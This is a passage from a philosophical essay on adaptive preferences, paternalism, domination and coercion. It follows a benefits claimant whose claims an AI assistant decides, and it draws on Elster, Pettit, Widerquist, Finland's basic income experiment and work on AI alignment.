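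They could also be sincerely wrong. Ana might understand the office's reasons and still think a monthly meeting is not worth her time. From outside, her refusal would look the same as one caused by confusion. Molander and Torsvik add that an idealised judgement must be one that real claimants would reach on sober reflection. Otherwise the official is still imposing a view about what goals claimants should have, only less obviously.

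Using a predictive model to answer the question would not remove this difficulty. The office could train one on claimants' records, but those records contain no choices by claimants who were offered a caseworker and knew the machine's error rate. The developers would have to make their own assumptions about what such claimants would choose, and Ana could not easily find out what those assumptions were.

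The office would discover its mistakes only if the people it overrode could reverse the change. Suppose the model predicts that 300 of 1,000 satisfied claimants would want a person to check the decisions on their claims if they understood how often the machine was wrong. The office moves all 300 to human checking, which takes two weeks. If they can easily switch back and 200 of them do, the office learns that its model was probably wrong about most of them. If they cannot switch back, the office will count all 300 as successes, and it may treat their complaints as further signs of the adaptation it was trying to correct.

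Later approval doesn't settle the matter either. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person judged from one time in her life and unobjectionable judged from another, because some experiences change people so deeply. People can also adapt to whatever an official imposes on them, including a measure meant to correct an earlier adaptation. If the office made Ana attend monthly meetings, she might grow to like them, but she might equally have grown to like the machine, and in both cases the office could point to a contented claimant.

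The example of the women in Andhra Pradesh is more convincing because they had experienced both ways of living, and because dirty water makes people ill whether or not they mind it. The case for looking past what people say is strongest when there is evidence of harm besides their opinions, such as untreated illness or an underpaid benefit, and much weaker when the only sign of harm is that someone wants something an official thinks she should not want.

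In harder cases of that kind, officials can often look past what people say without overruling them. Staff at Ana's office could recheck a sample of fast decisions after the money has gone out. Ana would still get paid before Friday, and if staff found that the machine had underpaid her, the office could pay her the rest even though she had never complained.

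## The case for changing the terms of dependence

Rechecking fast decisions would get Ana some of the money she was missing, but the office could drop the rechecks next year and she could not stop it. Deference and paternalism both leave the office with that power and differ only in how they would have the office use it. Supporters of structural remedies think the power itself is the problem. Ana's answer may be sensible, and interpreting it more cleverly would not improve her position.

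### A kind office is still in charge

This argument draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy (unconnected with the American party) which holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive the tradition, defines domination as having the capacity "to interfere with impunity and at will" in some of another person's choices (quoted in Taylor 2017, *Exit Left*).

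The definition is about what powerful people can do, whether or not they do it. A slave with a gentle master is still a slave and has to keep the master gentle. Pettit's test is whether people can look others in the eye without the fear or deference that such power might inspire. Taylor points out that even tax inspectors with complete integrity frighten people, because they could abuse their position. Ana's managers may be unusually kind, but she would still word her feedback carefully.

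Republicans accept some kinds of interference. In one of Pettit's examples, you give a friend the key to your alcohol cupboard and tell them not to return it without 24 hours' notice. If your friend refuses to return it sooner, they are following your instructions. Similarly, the office could set aside part of Ana's benefit for rent if she asked for this and could cancel the arrangement. It could not justify compulsory monthly meetings this way, because she never asked for them and cannot cancel them.

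Taylor also says that people who live under arbitrary power become anxious and flatter those in charge. Some do so insincerely (roughly, preference falsification). Taylor thinks it is worse that others do so because they have adopted their masters' views (roughly, adaptive preference). If Taylor is right, an office that keeps this much power over claimants will keep getting unreliable answers however well it words its questions.

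The office could reply that the machine has made Ana freer. The caseworkers she remembers could lose her form or take a dislike to her, and Taylor worries about this kind of discretion. Welfare officials decide who meets the conditions for benefits and cut off those who don't, and they can use that power to take bribes, protect their own jobs or pursue their politics. Appeals limit this discretion but cannot eliminate it. A program that applies fixed rules takes some of this power away from clerks. But managers still choose the rules, including how suspicious a claim must look before the machine stops the payment, so every claimant is now at the mercy of whoever sets that threshold.

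### The power to refuse

Republicans have mostly tried to control power through votes, courts and protest. Taylor would rely more on letting people leave, and cites Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred customers is not absolutely dependent on any one of them. People who can leave don't have to explain themselves to anyone, and those who stay may be listened to more.

Having many providers doesn't help someone who wants to refuse them all. Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, illustrates this with a story about a casino in the Nevada desert. At first, anyone who dislikes its unfair games can drive past. Twenty years later, casinos own all the land in the state, and nobody can eat or sleep there without working for one of them. Each owner truthfully tells the traveller that he is free to go elsewhere, but he can only go to another casino.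 Ana would be in a similar position if she could choose among five benefits offices that all used the same assistant and the same rules.

Widerquist calls people propertyless if they cannot meet their basic needs without serving someone who controls resources, even if they own a few things. They lack the freedom to say no. As a remedy, Widerquist proposes a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone that covers basic needs.

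Later in the story, reformers turn the casinos into a cooperative run on principles they consider fair. When a badly off worker wants to quit, a review board tells him that he is no longer exploited, because it has imagined his point of view and given it priority. He replies that the board should show him the jobs and let him say when they are good enough. His answer is a better response to paternalism than insisting that he is always right about his own interests. If he could refuse and still eat, his decision to take a job would be real evidence that the job was acceptable. The same goes for Ana and any training course the office wants her to attend.

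An unconditional income would help much less where there is no alternative to buy, as in a village with one clinic. It would also be expensive. Taylor calculates that paying every American $5,000 a year, less than half the poverty line for a single person, would have taken about 45 per cent of the federal budget in 2013, before any savings on other benefits. Taylor's own proposals include a basic income, but he takes seriously a right-wing objection to it. The objection is that higher taxes lead to more evasion, so the government would have to give tax inspectors more power, and some people would fear the inspectors instead of the officials they fear now.

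### Finland lifts the conditions

Finland's basic income experiment is the best-known test of removing conditions from government benefits. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), the country paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month, tax-free, throughout 2017 and 2018. Officials picked them at random from people who were receiving unemployment benefit from Kela, the national social insurance institution, in November 2016, and the rest formed the control group. Taking part was compulsory, so the results do not depend on who would have volunteered.

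The payment was the same size as the basic benefit it replaced, but recipients did not have to look for work and kept the payment if they found some. Heikki Hiilamo, a professor of social policy, explains in the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results* that they also no longer reported their earnings and faced no sanctions for refusing programmes such as training. People in the control group could lose two months' benefit for a refusal.

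Lifting the conditions made little difference to how much people worked. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing welfare traps*, found no statistically detectable change in days of employment in the first year, despite a 23-point cut in the participation tax rate (the percentage of full-time pay effectively lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits on taking a job). Between November 2017 and October 2018, recipients worked 78 days on average, six more than the control group. But the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefit at the start of 2018, and this affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the basic income.

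Most recipients also kept using the employment office. They no longer had to register there, yet the share who did was never more than 17 per cent below the control group's. According to Hiilamo, the research group concluded that most recipients had no problem with the conditions attached to employment services. That seems to go too far. People who use a service they are free to refuse probably find it useful, but this does not show that they approve of cutting the benefits of people who don't use it. If anything, it suggests that most of them did not need the threat of cuts. Some may also have registered because they knew the old rules would return in 2019.

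Recipients reported being more satisfied with their lives, less depressed and lonely, and more confident that they could manage financially. They also trusted other people and institutions more. Fortune (2019) reported preliminary average scores of 4.5 for trust in politicians and parties, against 4.0 in the control group, and 7.2 for trust in courts and police, against 6.9.

These findings are weaker than the employment figures, which came from official registers. They rest on a telephone survey that 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the control group answered. According to the University of Bath's *All you need is trust!* (2019), the researchers approached 5,000 people in the control group, so the survey compared roughly 600 recipients with 1,000 others. If contented recipients were more willing to talk, the survey would exaggerate the benefits. The researchers adjusted for differences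 in background but described the trust results as indicative only. They also had no survey from before the experiment for comparison.

Many of the 81 recipients interviewed said the payment had made them feel more autonomous. But some felt more pressure to find a job, and people whose lives had been difficult before the experiment generally still had the same problems.

Finland's experiment was only a partial test of Widerquist's idea. It covered unemployed people and left out workers in badly paid jobs, who might have used the money to quit. It lasted two years, so anyone who turned down a bad job knew the conditions would come back. Still, it gives governments some reason to doubt that unemployed people will stop looking for work as soon as nobody threatens them.

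### What could change at Ana's office

Ana's office cannot introduce a basic income, but it could give her an alternative to the machine, such as a caseworker she can reach in person, by telephone or by letter. This would help only if she could afford to wait. If the caseworker takes two weeks and her rent is due on Friday, she will use the machine whatever she thinks of it. The office could pay an advance to everyone who asks for a caseworker, so that they can pay their rent in the meantime. It should also let claimants change caseworkers, or they will again depend on one particular clerk.

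Taylor thinks that being able to leave restrains powerful people only if leaving is legal, affordable and harms their interests. Unlike a shop, which loses money when a customer leaves, a benefits office may save money when a claimant gives up. Human caseworkers probably also cost more than the AI system, so managers would have a reason to steer claimants back to it. Someone outside the office would therefore have to set a maximum waiting time for seeing a human caseworker and penalise the office for exceeding it.

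Laws can also make switching cheaper. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud computing customers the right to move their data and applications to another provider or to their own computers. The provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move. Providers can currently charge no more than the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they cannot charge for it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some older contracts, including those for custom-built services.

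The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to services that the European Commission has designated, such as Google's search engine and WhatsApp. The first companies designated as running these services, called gatekeepers, have had to comply since March 2024. Gatekeepers must let users transfer their data free of charge, with continuous and real-time access if users want it. This data portability lets people take their history with them when they leave. Designated messaging services must also connect with competitors that request it. This interoperability lets people leave without losing touch with those who stay.

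Neither law would give Ana another benefits office. Under the Data Act, the office would be the customer and could more easily replace its AI supplier if claimants complained about the assistant. A right to portable data could still help people like Ana if lawmakers extended it to public services. An independent adviser with a full copy of her file could check whether the machine had underpaid her, which would help her complain even though she could not leave.

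Easier exit can also hurt the people who stay, as Hirschman warned. Suppose the office receives 50 complaints a year, 40 of them from the best-educated fifth of claimants. A second office opens, but moving there costs £300 in travel and paperwork. If the best-educated fifth leave, the first office will receive only 10 complaints and may conclude that its service has improved.

Taylor accepts that this can happen but argues for making leaving even cheaper. As the cost falls, the most vulnerable people first become less secure, because their best advocates leave, and then more secure, because they can leave too or credibly threaten to. If the state paid the £300 and the first office lost funding with each departure, its managers would have to worry about losing any of the 100 claimants. Taylor adds that better-off people can usually leave a bad service already, so the practical choice is whether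 to let everyone else leave too. The argument is theoretical, and James and John's experiment with GP practices did not support it.

Taylor recommends vouchers to help people move away from the poorest American communities, and he cites evidence that an earlier programme improved adults' health and their children's prospects. He accepts that this could mean abandoning some places altogether, which would be hard on anyone too old or ill to move.

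Some dependence is unavoidable. A prisoner cannot choose another prison doctor, and few people can move to another country for its benefits system. Taylor concedes that at the national level votes, courts and protest are nearly the only tools available. People can depend on a service without being at anyone's mercy if they have a right to it that someone independent will enforce.

For Ana, this means complaint and appeal procedures that she can afford to use. If an appeal takes ten weeks and she has enough savings for one week, she needs the office to keep paying her until someone decides the appeal. The person who hears the appeal should not work for the office, and her feedback should never reach anyone who handles her claim. Telling people that they can appeal is not enough. Dong and colleagues found that mentioning appeals had little effect on people's answers.

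Claimants could also help set the rules, for example by holding seats on a board that decides how many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable. Taylor generally distrusts such arrangements because the representatives may use their power for their own ends. That is a reason to let claimants vote representatives out, but not a strong reason to leave the decision with managers, who also have their own ends. A greater danger is that most claimants will vote for speed because the machine has never harmed them, so the board should not be able to remove anyone's right to appeal.

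### Standards that claimants could accept

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes something similar for AI systems in general. It argues that developers should align each system with standards for its role, which the people it affects would negotiate, rather than with users' preferences. Some training already works roughly like this. When companies ask people to rate a model's replies, they often ask whether a reply meets standards for a good assistant, such as being helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether the rater personally enjoys it.

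The standards for a benefits assistant might require it to warn people before stopping a payment and to transfer them to a human on request. Ana could still choose the fast decision. But suppose 95 of 100 claimants are happy with the assistant, and it has wrongly stopped payments to the other five. The average satisfaction score would be excellent even though the assistant was failing at its job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to those most directly affected by a harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. In some serious disagreements, designers might give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly.

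An agreement might be fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting point, but this test depends on which starting point is chosen. If the office chose a starting point of no benefits at all, Ana would gain from almost any system, including one without appeals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more demanding test, in which designers must justify the standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They add that when AI systems exercise power over people, the standards should be legitimate as well as fair.

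Where people have not agreed to a set of standards, the paper would let designers use standards those people would hypothetically accept. This saves time, and no contract can cover everything. But Widerquist's review board also claimed to have imagined the worker's point of view, and an office has the same interest in the result whether it imagines Ana's agreement or her informed preferences. Hypothetical agreement is much safer if claimants can later reject it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that technical work will not be enough, and that societies need institutions in which people can reach free and fair agreements.

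*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and those institutions with what people value. The paper argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator intends and still cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. Its main example is a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The platform records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. In Ana's case, a wish to pay the rent on time could become a satisfaction score, and then a lower cost per claim.

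Their remedy is to record people's values in a more structured way, including the reasons behind their choices. A bare preference for career over relationships, for example, looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. If the office recorded only that Ana prefers fast decisions, it would buy a faster machine. If it also recorded that she needs money by Friday, it might realise that an advance payment would serve her just as well and leave time for a person to check her claim.

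Edelman and colleagues also suggest intermediaries that would negotiate with AI companies on behalf of thousands of users and pay the companies according to how much those users benefited. This could give individuals some of the bargaining power they lack. But Ana's office pays for the assistant, so an intermediary acting for claimants would need control over part of the office's payment to the supplier. Claimants would also need to be able to dismiss the intermediary, or they would depend on one more organisation.

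Some early evidence suggests that people will accept such methods. In one study described in the paper, a language model interviewed Americans about what matters in difficult decisions, and participants then judged which values were wiser in particular situations. In a representative sample, 89 per cent considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win. However, they were advising on how ChatGPT should answer other people, not negotiating with an office that controlled their income. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

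### Ana's rent is due on Friday

Edelman and colleagues note that democratic regulation can take years or decades to respond to new technology. Ana cannot wait that long, so someone who wants structural change can side with the defenders of deference for now and give her the fast decision.

A temporary arrangement could become permanent. Once nearly everyone uses the machine, the office can cite its empty waiting room as proof that nobody wants a caseworker. To guard against this, it could record next to every satisfaction score that no caseworker was available when people answered. Lawmakers could also set a deadline for the office to offer a caseworker. If the office missed it, the penalty should come out of the budget for managers' pay, because switching off the machine would hurt claimants most.

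## Does it matter that a preference adapted to few options?

Suppose an independent researcher asks Ana, anonymously, whether she would like a caseworker who could decide her claim as quickly as the machine does. She says she would rather keep the machine. She has no reason to fear the researcher, and her rent would arrive on time either way. A defender of deference would accept her answer. An opponent would point out that she has had only the machine to deal with, and may have stopped wanting a caseworker because she couldn't have one. They disagree about whether the way someone came to have a preference can discredit it.

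### Elster's fox

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which named adaptive preferences, starts from a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, these utilitarians must say he loses nothing when someone keeps them from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them. Elster found it hard to see how the fox's opinion could then justify keeping them from him.

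On Elster's account, the merits of the remaining options don't explain why a person comes to prefer them. The person also doesn't notice the change, which happens "behind the back of the agent concerned" (quoted in Colburn 2011, *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*). LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this kind of preference as a reaction to cognitive dissonance, here the pain of wanting something one can't have.

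People also adjust their wants on purpose. A runner with a ruined knee might try to learn to enjoy swimming. Elster calls this character planning and has no objection to it. He even opens his chapter with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer, which asks for the serenity to accept what one cannot change.

Elster noticed that people who adapt unconsciously usually disparage what they can't have, often more than they need to, while people who deliberately change their preferences usually learn to value what they can have. So it would be a bad sign if Ana said only that caseworkers are useless, and a better one if she could name things she likes about the machine. Her complaints wouldn't prove that she had adapted unconsciously, though, because the caseworkers she remembers really were slow and sometimes rude.

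### Colburn's search for the difference

Both the fox and the runner change what they want because of what they can't have. Colburn agrees with Elster that only the fox's change is troubling, but thinks Elster never properly explained why. He finds three possible explanations in Elster's work and rejects them all.

Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own preferences. But a runner's decision to take up swimming has causes too, so having causes does not distinguish planning from adaptation.

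Most preferences form unconsciously, so the fact that adaptation is unconscious is probably not what makes it troubling. Hardly anyone decides to become hungry or sleepy, for example, and it would be odd to conclude that eating and sleeping threaten people's autonomy.

Elster also says that drives shape our preferences in adaptation, while meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have) shape them in character planning. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes has a meta-preference. Colburn takes this idea most seriously because it fits a well-known theory of autonomy developed by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. In that theory, people govern themselves by reflecting on their desires and accepting or changing them in light of their higher-order preferences.

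Marilyn Friedman's example of an obedient wife shows what is wrong with Elster's account of character planning. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to stop having such disobedient wishes. If she unconsciously suppresses her reluctance, a higher-order preference has reshaped a lower one, so Elster would have to call this character planning. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she listened to her reluctance and questioned her wish to be obedient. Colburn adds that this wish could itself be an adaptation to a society with few openings for independent-minded women, in which case her approval of her own obedience would be weak evidence that she is autonomous.

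Colburn's own answer is covert influence. He takes autonomy to mean deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as the person is unaware of it. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp: a cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film, and people in the audience buy ice cream in the interval, believing they simply fancy some. If they learn about the adverts, they may still want it, but the explanation has to change. Either they have found a reason of their own, or they now regard the desire as an unwanted craving.

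The fox is in the same position as the audience. He can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them. The runner knows all along why she is learning to like swimming, and she comes to like it anyway. Ordinary unconscious preferences also pass this test, since few people would stop liking a song on learning that they first heard it on a happy holiday.

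A researcher applying the test would tell Ana that she may prefer the machine because there was nobody else. She might reply that this is probably how it started, but that she likes being able to report a change at midnight without anyone sighing at her. Her preference would then no longer depend on not knowing how it may have formed. But people are good at producing reasons when challenged. Ana might have thought of this reason only because she was challenged, and neither she nor the researcher could easily tell.

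### Is adaptation a red herring?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptation can't explain why the usual examples, such as women who accept mistreatment, would be a problem for theories that respect people's preferences. He took no position on whether they are a problem.

Two comparisons make this plausible. The runner's new love of swimming came from having fewer options, but nobody would discount it, so adaptation can be harmless. A preference can also be troubling without adaptation. Imagine a woman who has always thought she deserved less food than her husband, and who never had a different preference to give up. Her preference is just as worrying as that of a woman who adapted.

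*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that people sometimes make a mistake when they adapt, because they change the meaning of the reasons behind their preference. For example, Ana might always have said that she wanted good service, but she once meant someone who listened and now means a quick answer. She would feel consistent, although she had given something up.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that people make a different mistake when they stop wanting something because wanting it hurts. The pain gives them a reason to stop wanting it, but it isn't evidence about whether the thing is worth having. In the same way, an offer of money to believe that the number of stars is even gives you a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true. Enoch calls such preferences irrational in one respect, but he thinks adapting can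 still be wise overall, and sometimes necessary to get through a hard life. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes, by asking whether the fox didn't do better to dismiss the grapes than to complain.

Donald Bruckner goes further in the fox's defence, arguing in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many of these preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. Ana's preference would presumably pass this test if she thought about it and approved, but Friedman's wife might approve of her obedience too.

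The best reply to Dorsey is Elster's original problem. Suppose Ana would have said she preferred caseworkers if the office had kept them instead of buying the machine. Her answer would have favoured whatever the office did, so it can't help anyone judge whether the office did the right thing. This holds even if her preference is rational and she is better off getting what she wants. A follower of Dorsey could answer that if Ana would be content either way, the office has no reason, as far as she is concerned, to choose one over the other. That may be true of her comfort, but it ignores whatever doesn't affect her contentment, such as how often each system gets her payment wrong.

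### When injustice shaped the preference

Enoch also defines adaptive preferences much more narrowly. Like Baber, he distinguishes making the best of limited options from a change in what someone prefers. A teenager who lacks the talent to be a composer and settles for philosophy, her second choice, has adapted only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing even if both were open to her. If she gives up music because it would ruin her friendships, she is responding to a drawback of pursuing music, and her preference has not adapted.

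By this standard, Ana's answer on the feedback form was not adaptive. Her answer to the researcher might be, because she said she would prefer the machine to a caseworker if both were equally fast, and she can't have a caseworker.

Enoch thinks injustice makes a preference less a person's own but, like Dorsey, he doesn't think adaptation alone does. In his main example, a woman in a strongly patriarchal community goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, and she wholeheartedly approves of doing so. A social order that routinely violates her rights has shaped this preference, so when she acts on it she is not really the author of her own life. The fox's preference is different because nobody wronged him. Enoch says the case would change if Aesop had stolen the fox's grapes.

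Injustice makes a preference suspect only if it causes the preference in a certain way. Enoch describes a kidnapper's victim who spends years in a room with a piano, learns to love playing it, and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping led to this love, but the love is no less his. People can also make a suspect preference their own, perhaps by understanding how injustice produced it and then endorsing it.

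Applying this to Ana means deciding whether the office wronged her by getting rid of its caseworkers. If the law entitled her to a human decision, the office did wrong her. If the office ran out of money for a service it never owed anyone, her preference may be adaptive without being any less her own. Even if the office wronged her, Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the final say over one's life. Ana's preference might fall short as an expression of her deep commitments, but an official who overruled it would still be taking away her final say.

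*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prides himself on needing nobody. He can't fight the oppression alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over time working with them becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Now he would choose to fight alongside them even if he could win alone. Oppression produced this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that this makes it any less the man's own.

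Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's test is circular. Whether a society is unjust depends partly on whether its members get what they want, excluding wants that injustice has distorted. But on Enoch's account, nobody can identify the distorted wants without first knowing whether the society is unjust. Ana's office could have the same problem. Whether it wrongs claimants by offering only a machine may depend partly on whether they mind, but whether their not minding counts depends on whether it wrongs them. A legal right to a human decision would avoid this circularity, because the right doesn't depend on what claimants have come to want.

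Pettigrew more recently proposed, in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), looking at how injustice changed a preference and how much room it left people to make up their own minds. In his example, Holt never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from a partner and from a society that punishes childless people. Looking after the child makes Holt pay attention to what parenting is like, and games that once seemed dull start to seem like a way of growing close. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective. He contrasts Holt with someone who always puts others first because their family punished them for wanting anything. If that person offers a guest an ornament, he thinks the guest does some wrong by taking it.

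Ana could resemble Holt. She had to use the machine, but weekly use may have taught her things about it that she couldn't have known beforehand. But being forced to live with something can also wear a person down, and an observer may find it hard to tell whether someone has paid close attention or given up.

### How common adaptation is

Adapted preferences matter to poverty researchers because they can affect who is counted as deprived. Many surveys show people a list of ordinary goods and activities and ask which they lack. *A new approach to the direct consensual measurement of poverty* (Halleröd, 1994) describes how Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley separated the items people didn't want from those they couldn't afford, and counted only necessities that people couldn't afford towards their deprivation score. If someone has adapted to going without holidays and says she doesn't want one,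 the survey will record her as less deprived than a neighbour who wants a holiday but can't afford it.

Crettaz and Suter (2013), in *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, looked for this effect among roughly 1,300 Swiss-born citizens whom a national survey followed from 2006 to 2010. They counted how many of those five years each person spent in a household with less than 60 per cent of the median income, adjusted for household size. They then compared people's 2010 answers, allowing for current income, education, work, age and family.

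Among people lacking the same number of items, the odds of blaming a lack of money fell by about 13 per cent with each extra year of poverty. After five years the odds had halved, which would reduce a 50 per cent chance to about 33 per cent. People who had been poor for longer also said they needed less. If someone who had never been poor said they needed an income of 4,000 francs to make ends meet, the model would predict an answer of about 3,040 francs from a similar person after five years of poverty. The odds of being more satisfied with the household's income were 56 per cent higher after five years of poverty.

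These figures could have other explanations, though they look like strong evidence of adaptation. Crettaz and Suter compared people who had the same income in 2010, so those who had been poor for longer will often have seen their income rise, or at least not fall. They may have been more satisfied because their situation had recently improved. Some people may also have said they didn't want a holiday because they were embarrassed to tell the interviewer they couldn't pay for one. Only 1.8 per cent of the sample, or about two dozen people, were poor in all five years, so the five-year figures depend heavily on the assumption that each year of poverty has the same effect.

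However, the number of items people lacked for any reason hardly changed with years in poverty, and neither did their satisfaction with life in general. An index that gave more weight to items most Swiss people considered necessary even rose slightly. Crettaz and Suter suggest that people find it harder to get used to lacking something that everyone around them regards as essential. If they are right, Ana will stop missing caseworkers more slowly while her friends still expect to deal with a person, and faster once every office has a machine.

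Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Crettaz and Suter report that Halleröd found the same problem in Swedish data in 2006. Berthoud, Blekesaue and Hancock note that British pensioners often have low incomes but report less deprivation than those incomes suggest. They may have learned to want less. But a quarter of low-income pensioner households in one study spent no more than two-thirds of their income, and some may have been saving for emergencies or their children.

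Adjusting to illness or disability can be a real gain. Enoch cites research, discussed by Peter Railton, on people who have had a colostomy, an operation after which the bowel empties into a worn bag. Those with a permanent colostomy report higher wellbeing than they had expected, and higher than people whose colostomy is temporary. Differences in their illnesses may explain some of the gap between the two groups. Still, it would be insulting to dismiss these patients' wellbeing as an illusion, because they have learned to live well with something that other people only imagine.

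They would also still rather not have the bag. Their contentment has grown, but their preference has not changed, so Enoch doesn't count them as having adaptive preferences. A hospital would be wrong to use their high wellbeing as a reason not to look for better treatments. Ana's office would make the same mistake if it took a rising satisfaction score as proof that she no longer wanted a caseworker. To find out, it would have to ask her, as the researcher did, to compare the machine with a caseworker she doesn't have.

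### What one would have to know about Ana

Ana could have come to prefer the machine in several ways, and the tests give different results for each. The table covers the case where the office owed her a caseworker. If it didn't, Enoch's objection does not apply.

| How Ana came to prefer the machine | Colburn: covert influence | Enoch: injustice | Pettigrew: room to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office ignored her requests, and without noticing she decided that caseworkers were no use anyway | Discredited | Discredited | Probably discredited |
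| She knew no caseworker was coming and taught herself not to mind | Sound | Doubtful, unless she has since endorsed it with her eyes open | Unclear, since the choice was hers but she had little to choose from |
| She had to use the machine and found things in it that she liked | Sound | Probably sound, like the love of the piano | Sound |

The office's files won't contain any of this. Ana may not know it either, because in the first case she would sincerely say that her opinion of caseworkers came from experience.

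The office could instead test whether her preference lasts by explaining how people come to dislike what they can't have, then giving her several months with a caseworker who is as quick as the machine. The explanation alone might only prompt her to think of new reasons for preferring the machine. Access to the caseworker alone might not be enough, since she could keep using the machine out of habit without asking herself why. If she understood where her preference might have come from, had used the alternative, and still wanted the machine, it would be hard to justify asking more of her.

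The office could test how much claimants' preferences, as a group, depend on which service they had first. Suppose it randomly assigns 100 new claimants to the machine and 100 to an equally fast caseworker. After six months, everyone tries the other service for a month and then chooses between them. If 80 of those who started with the machine choose it, and so do 75 of those who started with a caseworker, most people seem to prefer the machine for its own qualities. If the figures are 80 and 20, most people prefer whichever service they had first, and the office's satisfaction scores would have been much the same whichever service it had bought.

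## Does agreement count when refusing is not a real option?

Suppose Ana's liking for the AI assistant has passed every test for adaptation. Then the benefits office writes that from next month it will pay only people who agree to let the assistant decide their claims. Ana ticks the box to agree. She would have lost £800 a month by refusing, so the office would have got her agreement whatever she thought of the assistant.

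Her preference may be entirely her own, but it is unclear whether she gives the office permission for anything by ticking the box. To answer this, philosophers usually ask whether the office has threatened her or made her an offer.

### Threats, offers and baselines

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both definitions need a baseline for judging whether the person ends up worse or better off. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, traces most of the modern debate to a 1969 essay in which Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines. The expected baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what morally ought to happen.

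A robber's demand for money at gunpoint is a threat on either baseline, because people normally keep both their money and their lives, and they ought to. The baselines give different results in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought we should use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

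This rule can also select the expected baseline. In another of Nozick's examples, a drug dealer who usually charges an addict $20 a dose now also demands an unpleasant favour. Perhaps he morally should not sell the drug at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement to no sale, so the new demand is a threat.

Harry Frankfurt objected that if we always identify threats by comparing a proposal with what the person making it normally does, a shopkeeper threatens his customers whenever he raises his prices. Frankfurt looked instead at whether one person exploits another's dependence, so a butcher who charges more threatens a customer only if he has the customer in his power and takes improper advantage of it. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, replies that people can coerce without doing anything improper. A donor who threatens to stop funding a college unless it admits more women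 is coercing the college, even if he owes it nothing and is right that it should admit more women.

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 account of coercion requires both that the proposal be wrongful and that the victim be morally entitled to give in to it. Kiener illustrates the second condition with a person who may damage a car to save his arm but may not kill someone to save his flowers.

The threatened loss also has to be big enough. Zimmerman writes this as u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n, where A is doing what the other person demands, T is the threatened harm, u measures how good an outcome is for the victim, and n is a threshold that he doubts anyone can state precisely. The threat in "your money or your life" meets this threshold, unlike the one in "your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together". For Ana, the difference between having both the machine and £800 and having neither is surely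 large enough.

The table applies the three accounts to the office's letter. It covers Ana, whom the office has paid for years, and a newcomer whose first claim comes after the rule has become routine.

| | If the office owes them the benefit even if they refuse the machine | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | It threatens both | It threatens Ana, who is used to the money, but makes the newcomer an offer |
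| Frankfurt | It coerces both, by using their need to get something it has no right to demand | It coerces them only if it takes improper advantage of their need in some other way |
| Wertheimer | It coerces both, since neither has to go without food to resist | It coerces neither |

The verdict depends on whether the office owes the benefit, except in Ana's case under Nozick's account, where it depends on what Ana is used to. That exception is weak, because if only the expected baseline mattered, the office could turn a threat into an offer by keeping it up until nobody expected anything else, as the slave owner did.

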